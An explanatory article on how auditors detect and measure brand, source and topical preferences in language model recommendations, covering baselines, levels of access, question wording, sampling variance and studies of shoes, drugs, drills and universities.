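# Detecting consistent topical or commercial preferences in language model outputs

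## What a preference in a model's outputs is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which shoes to buy, which university to apply to and which website to trust. The answers often show a preference. A model may name the same brand in most of its answers about shoes, cite the same few outlets, or keep bringing up a subject the user never raised. An auditor measures such a preference and then checks whether anything about the product or the question justifies it.

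Preferences in a model's outputs have become more important commercially. ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026, when OpenAI began a test with some American users and said that the ads would not influence answers (Axios, *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By August, the company reported more than a billion weekly users (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). Assistants are also starting to make purchases. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that find, compare and pay for goods with little human involvement. A person who reads a list of five shoes still chooses among them, but if an agent always buys the first item on its own list, a brand that tops 60% of the lists gets 60% of the orders.

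### One answer is a single draw

Generation runs in a loop, as Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explains: the model adds one token, which is a word or part of a word, and uses the lengthened text to predict the next. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one. Multiplied together along the way, these probabilities give every complete answer *y* to a question *x* a probability of its own, P(*y* | *x*). The chance that an answer names brand A is then a sum over all the answers that contain the name:

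P(A named | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*), over every answer *y* that names A.

An auditor can't list every possible answer, so they ask the same question many times in fresh conversations. The share of answers that name an item at least once is its mention rate, which estimates the sum above. A single answer, such as a screenshot of one striking recommendation, is very weak evidence. If one model names A 60% of the time and another names it 30% of the time, an answer that names A is only twice as likely to come from the first model as from the second.

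The results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one. Suppose that at the decisive word brand A has a probability of 40%, B 35% and C 25%. Ordinary sampling gives A in about two answers out of five. At temperature zero every answer is A, so an auditor who repeats the question may mistake a narrow lead for an overwhelming one.

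### Preference and favouritism

A preference is a stable tilt in a model's outputs toward an item, a source or a topic, relative to a stated baseline. The baseline is the distribution with which the auditor compares the outputs, such as market shares, another model's answers, or the model's responses to the same text under another name. "Stable" means that the tilt survives repetition and ordinary changes of wording. The term "preference" does not imply that the model likes anything. Favouritism is a narrower term for a preference that the item's merits and the user's request do not explain, whether or not anyone intended it.

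In an invented example, an auditor asks a model for beginner running shoes in 100 fresh conversations, and 60 of the answers name brand A. That count shows a preference only when compared with a baseline. The preference is slight if comparable models name A in 58 of 100 answers, and large if they name it in 20. Market share is harder to use as a baseline because assistants tend to list several brands at once. If A sells 20% of all running shoes, appearing in 60% of answers looks like three times its market share. But if every answer lists five brands, A fills only 60 of 500 places, or 12%, so the same answers name A less than its sales would suggest.

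Say the tilt survives a sensible comparison. It could still have quite different origins, and the count of 60 would look the same under each:

- **Market share.** A outsells its rivals, and the answers mirror what people buy.
- **Quality.** A's shoes suit beginners better than the alternatives do.
- **Training data.** The text from which the model learned discusses A more often or more warmly, whatever the shoes are like.
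- **Payment.** Someone paid for the brand to appear.

If the model prefers A only because A is better, that preference is not favouritism. A preference caused by an accident of the training data or by a payment is favouritism, though only the payment involves a decision to promote A. It is disputed whether a preference caused by market share counts. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, observe that established brands often have higher trust and better quality control, so recommending them may serve the average buyer, but that a fair recommender should judge a product independently of its maker's prominence. Two auditors with the same measurements can therefore disagree about whether a model shows favouritism, unless they first settle whether popularity counts as merit. The causes also reinforce one another, since a brand that sells well collects more reviews,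 which end up in the training data.

In March 2025, Rienecker and her co-authors put 207 questions about running shoes to three models that have since been replaced by newer ones. Nike was the brand that appeared most often among the first five recommendations from GPT-4o (85.9% of answers) and DeepSeek-V3 (72.5%), while Brooks appeared most often in those from Gemini 1.5 Flash (69.8%). The shoes on the market were the same for all three, so quality and sales cannot explain why Gemini's leading brand was different. The cause must be in the models or the products around them. The percentages are harder to compare, because across the study Gemini made a direct recommendation only 73% of the time, against 97.5% for GPT-4o.

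The same team then compared the answers with sales. Of the ten largest brands, four were American, three European and three Asian, but the models' top suggestions were mostly American. Rienecker and colleagues call the general pattern favouritism toward American entities. By the definitions above, the running-shoe result establishes a preference relative to sales, but whether it is favouritism remains open because nobody measured whether the American shoes were better. The sales list they cite also ranks footwear companies by revenue, which covers much more than running shoes.

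### What a model can favour, and the acts that show it

The favoured object may be a product, a source or a topic. Products, here including hotels, cities and universities, have identifiable rivals, so an auditor can list them and count how often each appears. Sources are the outlets and websites on which an answer relies, and a preference among them can affect what the user learns about everything else. A model has a topical preference when a subject keeps turning up in its answers to unrelated requests. This is the hardest of the three to audit because there is no natural list of rival topics and the auditor may not know which subject to look for.

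A preference can also appear in different acts. Monaco and colleagues count a brand as *mentioned* if the answer names it anywhere, and as *cited* if the answer lists the brand's own website as a source. Either can happen without the other. *Recommending* is stronger than mentioning, since an answer that warns against a brand also mentions it. *Choosing* means picking from options that the auditor supplies, so a brand cannot lose merely because the model never brought it up. *Buying* commits the user's money, usually to one item. A model might mention brand A in most answers but pick it in only a third of direct comparisons, so a finding about one act may not hold for the others.

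### Where a preference can sit

Users usually interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with a system prompt, web search, memory and advertising. A preference can come from any of these components.

The deepest layer is the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn input into output. Developers set them in stages:

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web.
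- In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to users' requests.
- In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, and training makes the better-rated one more probable and the rejected one less so.
- In reinforcement learning, it generates answers of its own, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well.

*WildTrace* (2026) describes fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as the usual sequence after pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes them by what they teach: fine-tuning teaches form, preference optimisation teaches taste, and reinforcement learning teaches judgement, checked by a program such as a software test. The "preference" in preference optimisation is that of the people or models that rate the answers. It is different from a tilt in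 the outputs, though it can produce one, for instance if raters give higher marks to answers with familiar brand names.

The amount of data used in a training stage is a poor guide to that stage's influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 4.6 trillion training tokens for OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers published all its training data. Fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning together account for 1.6 billion of these, or roughly one in 2,900. Yet small additions of this kind change behaviour a great deal. InstructGPT was an early model that OpenAI trained on feedback from about 40 people, most of them English speakers. Türkoğlu recounts an experiment in which raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. Rienecker and her co-authors suspect that brand preferences come mainly from imbalances in training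 text, and that users' clicks and endorsements reinforce them later, but they did not test either idea.

A preference can also come from the system prompt, the instructions that the operator of a service places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. Without changing the weights, the operator could shift brand A's mention rate overnight by adding one line that tells the model to suggest the operator's own range of shoes, and could reverse the shift by deleting that line.

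Retrieved pages form another layer, because the text an assistant finds when it searches the web becomes part of its input. Türkoğlu describes a small test in which a model drew on a copy of Wikipedia from 2016. It correctly answered 70% of questions about the world leaders of 2016 and 4% of those about the leaders of 2018, and the researchers could change its answers by swapping the copy, without retraining the model. To separate the effect of search from that of the weights, Monaco and his co-authors put shopping questions from the Italian market to three search assistants with web search off and then on, and collected 19,200 answers. Popular brands already had an advantage with search off, and search did not remove it. This may be partly because the layers interact. GPT-5.5 writes its first search query before it receives any web page, so when the user has named no brand, any brand in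 that query comes from the model itself and influences which pages come back. Switching search on also does not guarantee that a model will use it. Gemini 3.6 Flash searched in only 44% of the cases where it could.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system that selects ChatGPT's ads. Under that design, a sponsored card beneath an answer is a paid placement, not evidence of a preference in the answer itself. Payments could still influence the answer through the system prompt or the training data.

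### What an auditor can see

How much of this an auditor can untangle depends on access.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What it adds in the case of brand A |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Answers to questions of the auditor's choosing | How often A appears, and under which wordings |
| Probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | A's odds against its rivals at a given point in a sentence |
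| Weights and activations | The learned numbers, and the values the model computes from them for a given text | Whether some internal signal goes with the brand, and whether changing that signal changes the recommendation |
| Training data | Texts, example answers and ratings from each stage | How often, and how favourably, the data discuss A |

Any member of the public has chat access, also known as black-box access, and an audit that relies on it alone is an output-based audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum that any auditor should have, partly because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. However, the results are faithful only to the version the auditor queried. A model queried through an API, without the consumer app's system prompt and search, is a different system from the one the app's users get. *Black-Box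 Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) raises two further difficulties. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, so the auditor's choice of questions shapes the result, and an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study the system's components separately. For example, a mention rate of 60% in a chat window could come from the weights or from one line in the system prompt.

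A model's output probabilities remove some of the guesswork of sampling. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators can use them to estimate a distribution directly. An auditor can stop a sentence just before the brand name and read the probability of each brand. This covers only that one sentence, and brand A may still appear three paragraphs later, so the auditor still needs to count mentions over whole answers. Companies also have a reason to withhold the probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and architecture.

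An auditor who has the model's weights can run the model and record its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for a piece of text. In internal-feature analysis, the auditor searches these numbers for directions that correspond to recognisable concepts, often using a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder.

Examining training data requires a different kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box". For models with public training data, Liu and colleagues' tool OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches between an answer and the data within about five seconds. Its makers warn against reading a match as a cause. Finding a thousand pages in praise of brand A would show that the model had the opportunity to learn the preference, but showing that those pages produced it would require training the model again without them or running a comparable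 experiment. Saved copies of a model from each stage of training can provide a clue with less computation than retraining. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released such copies along with all their data, so an auditor could measure the mention rate after each stage, such as pretraining or fine-tuning, and find where it rises sharply.

These kinds of access cannot be ranked on a single scale, and the term "grey-box" can obscure this because it is used in two ways. Casper's and Charnock's teams use it for a partial view of the model's internals, such as its probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the access of a business that runs a service on another company's model, which can read the system prompt, the store of retrieved documents and the logs, but not the weights. A researcher who downloads a public model, by contrast,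 can read all the weights but cannot see the instructions that a shop has added to its own copy. Suppose the shop's assistant names brand A in 60% of its answers and the downloaded model does so in 20%. If the weights and sampling settings are the same, the researcher can infer that something in the shop's set-up raises the rate, but would need the shop's records to find out what.

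## Choosing a baseline and wording the questions

Before putting any question to a model, an auditor has to choose a baseline. The choice can decide the verdict, because every baseline carries an assumption about how an impartial adviser would answer. Suppose again that a model names the invented brand A in 60% of its answers about running shoes. An auditor could judge that figure against any of six baselines:

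| Baseline | What looks like favouritism | What the auditor assumes | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A appears more often than its average rival | All the rivals are equally good | If two products are good and twenty are poor, sound advice looks biased |
| Market share | A appears more often than its sales predict | Sales follow merit | A model that repeats the market leader's name passes, and one that finds a good small brand fails |
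| Expert practice | A appears more often than specialists choose it | Specialists choose on merit | Specialists have habits, budgets and sponsors of their own |
| Other models | A appears more often than in comparable models' answers | The other models are impartial | A preference that all the models share becomes invisible |
| An earlier version of the model | A appears more often than before an update | The earlier version was impartial | Old preferences cancel out, and a real improvement in A's shoes looks like bias |
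| The same text under another name | The model picks a text more often when it carries A's name | The name holds no information about quality | A record of reliability may be a fair reason to trust a name |

### Which rivals, and which market

To use equal shares as a baseline, the auditor still has to decide which brands count as rivals. If every answer lists five brands, equal treatment would put each brand in 50% of answers if there are 10 brands, or in 10% if there are 50. Brand A's 60% is slightly above the first baseline and six times the second.

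The list of rival brands has to come from outside the model's answers, because those answers omit any brand the model never names. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, took their list mainly from market research and added brands that came up in trial runs. They then asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise, and repeated each request 40 times per model. The models never named Craftsman or Black+Decker for drills, or L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer for jackets.

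A market baseline also depends on how the auditor measures popularity, so the same answers can look biased by one measure and fairly ordinary by another. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) found in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* that models disproportionately linked global brands with positive attributes, which gave reason to expect well-known brands to be recommended more often. But when Malthouse and colleagues compared the recommendations with salience, a score for how readily a brand comes to mind, they found little relation outside cruises. Even among cruise lines, Viking did well with a score of 70, while Disney, at 111, hardly appeared. Google search interest predicted much better how often and how high a brand appeared, although the correlation does not show that searches cause recommendations.

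Sales figures also have to come from a particular country, and the language of the question affects which country's brands appear. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that a model named a local supplier in every run when the question was in the local language, while its answers to English questions favoured global suppliers. *The Language Blind Spot* (2026), which covers twelve European languages, reports that moving from English to a brand's home language raised its share of recommendations by 0.80 for local brands, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.15 for global ones. An auditor who asked only in English and compared the answers with sales in Poland could find a strong preference for multinationals, even though people who write in Polish rarely encounter that preference.

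### Drug recommendations and real prescriptions

Medicines allow a cleaner comparison than shoes because several products often contain the same drug. For *Large Language Models Show Product Name Convergence in Drug Recommendations* (*Nature Health*, October 2026), Sato, Ueda and colleagues wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios, covering 123 combinations of a disease and an active ingredient and a range of social and economic circumstances. MedGemma, Llama 4, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then recommended a product for each patient. Each scenario specified the active ingredient, so the models chose only among products that contain it. Each ingredient had an average of 5.5 approved products, according to Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*.

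If first choices were split equally, each of these products would get about 18%. JST, a Japanese science agency that supported the research, reports in *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026) that a single product took 97.5% on average. If the researchers had used other models as the baseline, they would have found a much weaker preference, because the five models largely favoured the same products. Models do not always agree so closely. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), which covers several industries, reports a disagreement rate of about 40% between systems. When systems differ that much, comparing them can reveal a preference peculiar to one model.

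Real prescriptions were the most informative baseline in the drug study. The models tended to put brand-name drugs ahead of generics, and their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe. The researchers calculated that replacing the real mix of products with the models' choices would raise pharmacies' purchasing costs by $55.6 million a year, which Wanjek describes as roughly eleven times the original total.

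The case for calling this favouritism is stronger than it was for running shoes, because the products share an ingredient, which removes most of the differences in merit, and the recommended one has a higher price. Some differences remain, since products with the same ingredient may come in different doses or forms. The cost estimate also assumes that patients buy the exact products the models name. Pharmacists can often substitute a generic for a brand-name drug, so actual spending might rise by less. The favoured drugs tended to be prominent in Google searches and to have their own Wikipedia pages. This is consistent with familiarity as the cause, but the study did not alter the training data to test it.

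Sato's team also told the models to put cheaper or generic products first. The recommendations moved somewhat in that direction but stayed concentrated on a few products. A preference that partly persists despite an explicit request for something else is harder to defend as an interpretation of what the user wants.

Doctors' choices are not a neutral standard, however, because insurers' rules and drug companies' marketing influence them. A model could therefore depart from prescribing practice and give better advice. The same problem affects a comparison in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026). Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Judging which side was wrong would require knowing whether the extra tests helped the patients.

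### Four ways of asking for a brand

Even with a fixed baseline, the wording of a question can change which brand a model seems to prefer. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models four versions of the same question in 42 product categories, from soda to cloud providers. Three versions asked for a single name, using the verbs "name", "choose" and "recommend". The fourth took two turns, such as "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?" followed by "Which one would you pick?" Each model answered the one-name questions eight times per category and the two-turn question four times. Parikh then identified the consensus brand in each category, the most common answer across all the models.

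| Question | Running shoes | Browser | Search engine | Categories where the consensus differs from "name" | How often a model gives the brand it usually names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Nike | Chrome | Google | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose | Nike | Firefox | Google | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend | Brooks | Firefox | Google | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick | Brooks | Firefox | DuckDuckGo | 26 of 42 | 31% |

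Where the consensus changed with the wording, the models mostly gave a market leader when asked to name a brand and a smaller brand with a specialist following when asked to pick one. An auditor who only asked models to name a brand would report that they favour market leaders, while one who asked for a pick would report nearly the opposite in most categories. Both measurements would be correct, but "name a running shoe brand" is not a request for advice, so the answer is a poor guide to what a model would recommend to a shopper.

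The models' first-turn lists in the two-turn version help explain the switch. The brand that a model usually named still appeared in 83% of its lists. When it appeared, it came first 60% of the time, but the model then picked it only 37% of the time, not far above the 30% expected from a random draw from the list. Parikh's result therefore need not contradict the high rates for Nike that Rienecker and colleagues found. A model can list Nike nearly every time and still usually pick Brooks, though the two studies also tested different generations of models.

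Chance doesn't explain these shifts. When Parikh split the answers to "name" into two halves, both halves gave the same consensus brand in every category. Two small rewordings of "recommend", tried on 14 models, also made little difference, leaving the consensus unchanged in 34 to 36 of 39 categories. Parikh links the move toward the picked brand in open models mainly to preference optimisation.

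The format of the reply had a larger effect. Removing the instruction to reply with the name only changed the consensus for "recommend" in 31% of categories. That instruction also prevented non-answers. Models named no brand 58% of the time when they were asked in a single turn which brand they would pick and given no required format. An auditor who dropped those replies would be describing only the 42% of cases in which a model named a brand.

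### ChoiceEval, step by step

Parikh's questions isolate the effect of a verb, but they all come from the same bare template. Rienecker and colleagues wanted questions closer to those of real shoppers, and answers in ordinary prose. Their procedure, ChoiceEval, produced the running-shoe results above and works as follows:

1. The researchers define nine user profiles, drawing on consumer research. Among them are budget-conscious buyers, people who want the newest technology, and people who care about ethics and the environment.
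2. GPT-4o adapts each profile to a topic and writes 23 questions for it. For airlines, the profile "Performance and Quality" became frequent flyers and seekers of premium service, and one of its questions was about which airline alliances offer the most benefits. Nine profiles give 207 questions per topic, and the ten topics in the paper give 2,070. The researchers checked the questions by hand.
3. Each model under test answers every question in a fresh chat, without any history or description of the user.
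4. GPT-4o reads each answer five times and lists the top five recommendations each time. The five items with the most votes become the answer's top-five set. A person then merges variants such as "Paris" and "Paris, France".

The voting in step 4 guards against a single bad reading of a long answer. If *r*ᵢ(*k*) is the item that reading *i* puts in place *k*, the votes for an item *e* are

v(*e*) = Σᵢ Σₖ 1[*r*ᵢ(*k*) = *e*],

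where *i* and *k* both run from 1 to 5, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A human reviewer checked fifteen questions per topic and agreed with every extracted set.

ChoiceEval then computes two measures. The preferred entity inclusion rate, or PEIR, begins with the item *e*\* that appears in the most top-five sets for a topic. With *T*(*q*) as the top-five set for question *q*, and *Q* as the number of questions,

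PEIR = (1/*Q*) Σ 1[*e*\* is in *T*(*q*)], summed over all questions *q*.

This is a mention rate for the model's favourite, limited to the top five places. The geographic measure counts how many of those places go to each region. For American and European items it is

LOR = ln[(*n*_US + 0.5) / (*n*_Europe + 0.5)].

The researchers add 0.5 to each count so that the formula still works when a region's count is zero. An LOR of zero means the two counts are equal. Raising *e* to the power of the LOR turns it back into a ratio, so an LOR of 1.6 means about five American places for each European one. The researchers calculate the LOR for each of the nine profiles and use a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero.

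Averaged over the ten topics, the favourite appeared in 71.2% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers, 75.9% of GPT-4o's and 70.3% of DeepSeek-V3's. The topics varied a great deal. Each cell below gives the model's favourite, its inclusion rate, and the ratio of American to European places (converted from the LOR):

| Topic | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla, 90.7%; 2.4 to 1 | Tesla, 92.2%; 3.1 to 1 | Tesla, 88.9%; 2.0 to 1 |
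| Hotel chains | Marriott, 64.4%; 5.1 to 1 | Marriott, 77.2%; 3.2 to 1 | Marriott, 42.5%; 3.3 to 1 |
| Laptops | Lenovo, 69.9%; 80 to 1 | Dell, 85.3%; 143 to 1 | Dell, 82.1%; 56 to 1 |
| Universities | Stanford, 84.6%; 12 to 1 | Stanford, 64.4%; 8.6 to 1 | Stanford, 48.3%; 13 to 1 |
| Weekend getaway cities | Asheville, 30.6%; 47 to 1 | Portland, 28.0%; 5.5 to 1 | Paris, 51.2%; 0.4 to 1 |

An inclusion rate needs to be compared with a baseline. Some item will always have the highest rate, and in a small market that rate will be high even if the model chooses at random. If a model picked five of eight brands at random, each would appear in 62.5% of its answers on average. Samsung appeared in all of DeepSeek's answers about smartphones, but there are few large phone makers. Stanford's 48.3% is in some ways more striking, because the model could have named thousands of other universities.

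Rienecker and colleagues put more weight on how these favourites persist across profiles, which they take as a sign that the models respond too little to context. That suspicion is reasonable when a thrifty buyer and a luxury buyer get the same brand, but one brand can suit both. Samsung sells both cheap and expensive phones, and ChoiceEval records the brand but not the specific phone.

The built-in baseline for regions is equal shares, which can be very misleading for laptops. GPT-4o's ratio of American to European makers was 143 to 1, but Europe has few large laptop makers to recommend. Its ratio of American to Asian makers was only about 2 to 1, and Gemini showed no significant tilt between those two regions. The 143 also depends heavily on the 0.5 added to each count. One pass through a profile's 23 questions yields at most 115 places, so the ratio could not exceed 115.5/0.5, or 231,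 even if every place were American. With so few European places, a smaller added constant would have given a much larger ratio.

The researchers recognised that equal shares might not match the real world, and they compared some results with outside data. The comparison for universities is fairly convincing. The top ten of the QS world ranking for 2025 contained five European universities, four American and one Asian, whereas most of the universities in each model's top ten were American. The comparison for weekend getaways is weaker. All of Gemini's ten most frequent cities were in the United States, as were nine of GPT-4o's, while the ten cities with the most international visitors were all in Asia or Europe. But a city popular with international travellers may be a poor choice for a weekend trip, which depends on where the traveller lives, and the questions didn't say where that was. The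 researchers did ask the questions from Sweden, though, and Asheville, North Carolina, would be an odd weekend trip from there.

Overall, GPT-4o significantly favoured American over European items in all eight topics that the researchers compared by region, and American over Asian items in seven. The paper's results for electric cars are far below the odds of roughly 7 to 1 or higher that its discussion gives for Gemini and GPT in every comparison. The Chinese-made DeepSeek generally favoured American items less, except for universities, where its ratio of American to European ones was the highest of the three models.

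### Whether short questions predict realistic use

ChoiceEval's questions are more varied than Parikh's, but both studies rely on short requests without personal details. Research on gender bias suggests that such tests can mislead. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared seven models on gender stereotypes about occupations. In one short test, the models continued fragments such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words. In the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased in the short tests was the least biased in a realistic task no more often than a model picked at random would be.

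Lum's experiment tested gender rather than brands and used old models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families, but Parikh cites the problem as a limitation of the brand questions. Longer questions alone would not solve it, because results also differed between the realistic tasks in Lum's experiment. Similarly, a model's answers about shoes for a beginner may not predict its answers about shoes for a marathon.

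Parikh's additional checks answer part of the objection. The difference between "name" and "recommend" remained when models could reply freely, though the winning brand often changed. Parikh also gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search for the two-turn question, since people often use assistants that can search. It did not search in any of the 42 categories, and it moved away from the commonly named brand in 25 of the 26 where the other models had done so. These checks suggest the effect of the verb is real, but none of them included personal details in the question, such as a budget, a purpose or a history of sore knees.

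Malthouse and colleagues did add such details. They wrote 20 requests for a drill and 20 for a hiking jacket, each from an imagined buyer with particular needs. One buyer was a hobbyist who watches YouTube tutorials and spends weekends building things, and another was a teacher who takes students on field trips. Craftsman, which had been absent from every list of drills, appeared in 35.4% of them, while L.L.Bean rose from zero to only 5.4% of the jacket lists. The researchers picked these two brands because they had been missing, so their rates could not have fallen, and the result is weak evidence of how context affects brands in general. It does show that a brand never mentioned in response to a bare question can appear often when the question includes more detail.

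Too much context can create the preference an auditor is trying to measure. When the team wrote requests using phrases from the brands' own marketing, Craftsman appeared in 81.3% of lists and L.L.Bean in 88.5%. The models evidently knew both brands and associated them with those phrases. But few shoppers write like an advertisement, and using one company's language in a request would favor that company.

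Real requests would be the best source of wording, and Lum and colleagues recommend using them. GPT-4o wrote ChoiceEval's questions, and it was also one of the three models tested and read all the answers. The researchers' manual checks would catch a nonsensical question, but they might not reveal that the questions as a set differ from what people ask.

The mix of questions matters as much as their wording. A brand's overall mention rate is a weighted average,

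overall rate = Σ *w*ⱼ *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the mention rate for one type of question and *w*ⱼ is the share of users who ask that type. Suppose that 80% of people who want a drill simply ask for a drill, and 20% describe their needs as the hobbyist did. Using the measured rates of zero and 35.4%, Craftsman would appear in about 7% of all answers. If the proportions were reversed, it would appear in about 28%. The company that runs an assistant can estimate these weights from its logs. An outside auditor usually can't, and is on safer ground reporting the rate for each type of question separately.

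## How many answers to collect and how to count them

A model's answers vary for three reasons. Its words are sampled partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A user may phrase the same request differently, writing "top running shoes" instead of "best running shoes". Or the user may want something else, such as shoes for a marathon. Sending one prompt a thousand times averages out the randomness but gives no information about other wordings or other questions.

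### Random draws and changes of wording

Random sampling alone can make recommendations look inconsistent. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes an experiment by the companies SparkToro and Gumshoe.ai, in which hundreds of volunteers ran prompts 2,961 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. The chance that ChatGPT or Google returned the same list of brands for the same prompt was below 1 in 100. Stable preferences could still produce this much variation. If ten brands each appear in half of all answers, independently of one another, two answers will name exactly the same brands in only 1 of 1,024 pairs on average.

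In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of random sampling on answers with the effect of rewording the prompt. They collected about 12,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search. For half of these, they sent each of 50 prompts 30 times, unchanged, under each of four combinations of model and reasoning effort. For the other half, they wrote about five variants of each of about 20 requests and sent every variant 20 times under each of three of those combinations.

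The researchers measured how much two answers agree by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of brands that both recommend divided by the number that at least one recommends. Two lists of five brands that have three in common contain seven different brands in total, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. The last column below converts the averages into a rough number of shared brands. A CRM is a program for managing customer relations.

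| What differs between the two answers | Jaccard similarity | Shared brands in two lists of five |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | 0.50 to 0.61 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| The company whose model answers | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| The wording, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" | 0.288 | 2.2 |
| An added market, language or narrower need | 0.135 | 1.2 |

Rewording a request changed the recommendations about as much as switching to another company's model. More reasoning effort made little difference. The difference in the last row is less troubling, because a start-up with under 50 employees may well need different software from a large firm. Jack and colleagues also used different prompts for the unchanged runs and the rewordings, so part of the gap between them may come from the prompts' subjects.

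Parikh's small rewordings of "recommend" seemed to matter much less, since they rarely changed the consensus brand. But Parikh tracked only the leading brand, pooled over 14 models, while Jack's team compared whole sets of recommendations from single answers. Web search could also add to the difference, because a new wording can return different pages. Jack and colleagues favour this explanation but did not repeat the experiment with search off.

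The researchers conclude that counting mentions over a list of prompts is inherently unstable, and that a longer list is unlikely to fix this because people can phrase a request in so many ways. That conclusion is too strong, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and on how much the prompts differ, and hardly at all on how many other prompts exist. A poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a large country as in a small one. The harder problem is that outside auditors rarely have a random sample of what users type. The researchers work at Unusual, an AI-marketing firm, so they have a commercial interest in how companies measure their visibility.

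### Brand Recommendation Probability

For their study of drills, jackets and other products, Malthouse and colleagues defined two measures. Brand Recommendation Probability, or BRP@k, is the probability that a brand appears among the first *k* recommendations. An auditor estimates it with a mention rate that counts only those *k* places. The other measure, mean reciprocal rank, also takes account of position:

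MRR = (1/*n*) Σ 1/*r*ⱼ, summed over all *n* answers.

Here *r*ⱼ is the brand's place in answer *j*, and an answer that omits the brand adds zero. A brand that comes first in half of the answers and is absent from the rest has an MRR of 0.5 and a BRP of 50%. A brand that always comes second has the same MRR but a BRP of 100%, so both measures are worth reporting.

When the models answered the bare request for a drill with web search off, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi all had a BRP@5 of 100%. A list could hold at most five brands, so all 240 lists must have contained exactly these five and left out Craftsman. Another 240 repeats would presumably have given the same result. When the prompts described a buyer's needs, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists, and its MRR of 0.108 means it ranked roughly third when it appeared. There were 240 of these lists too, but they were more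 informative because they came from 20 different prompts.

### The dice roll method

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, addresses how often to repeat each prompt. He compares repeated prompting to rolling a die many times to test whether it is fair, and he reanalyses five earlier studies by his group. In the most useful of these, the group asked three models the same 250 questions, five times each, and counted how many of 50 tracked brands each answer named. Within each model, differences between questions accounted for 80% to 88% of the variance in these counts (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between repeated runs accounted for the rest.

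Żatuchin measures reliability with a coefficient called G, the share of the variance in the averages that reflects real differences between prompts or models instead of chance. With *V*_b as the variance between them, *V*_w as the variance between runs of the same prompt on the same model, and *n* as the number of runs,

G = *V*_b / (*V*_b + *V*_w/*n*).

For the 250 questions, *V*_b was 0.414 and *V*_w was 0.080, so G was 0.84 after one run and 0.96 after five. Żatuchin recommends choosing the number of runs from a pilot with about ten runs per prompt. The auditor uses the pilot to estimate both variances, then sets *n* = 4*V*_w/*V*_b, which makes G equal to 0.80. This rule does not always give a usable number. When Gemini answered five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, the number of brands in its answers differed so little between versions that the rule gave 56 runs, with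 a range of uncertainty from 19 to infinity.

A high G means that a few runs are enough to tell the questions apart, which is easy when the questions differ a lot. Those same differences make an average over a handful of questions unreliable. Even with a high G, an auditor may not be able to detect the effect of changing one prompt. Żatuchin simulated this with one model, one prompt and two conditions. With five runs per condition, a standard rank test detected a large difference in the number of brands only 15% to 19% of the time, and reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs. All these figures concern how many brands an answer names, and the variance in one particular brand's mention rate could be quite different.

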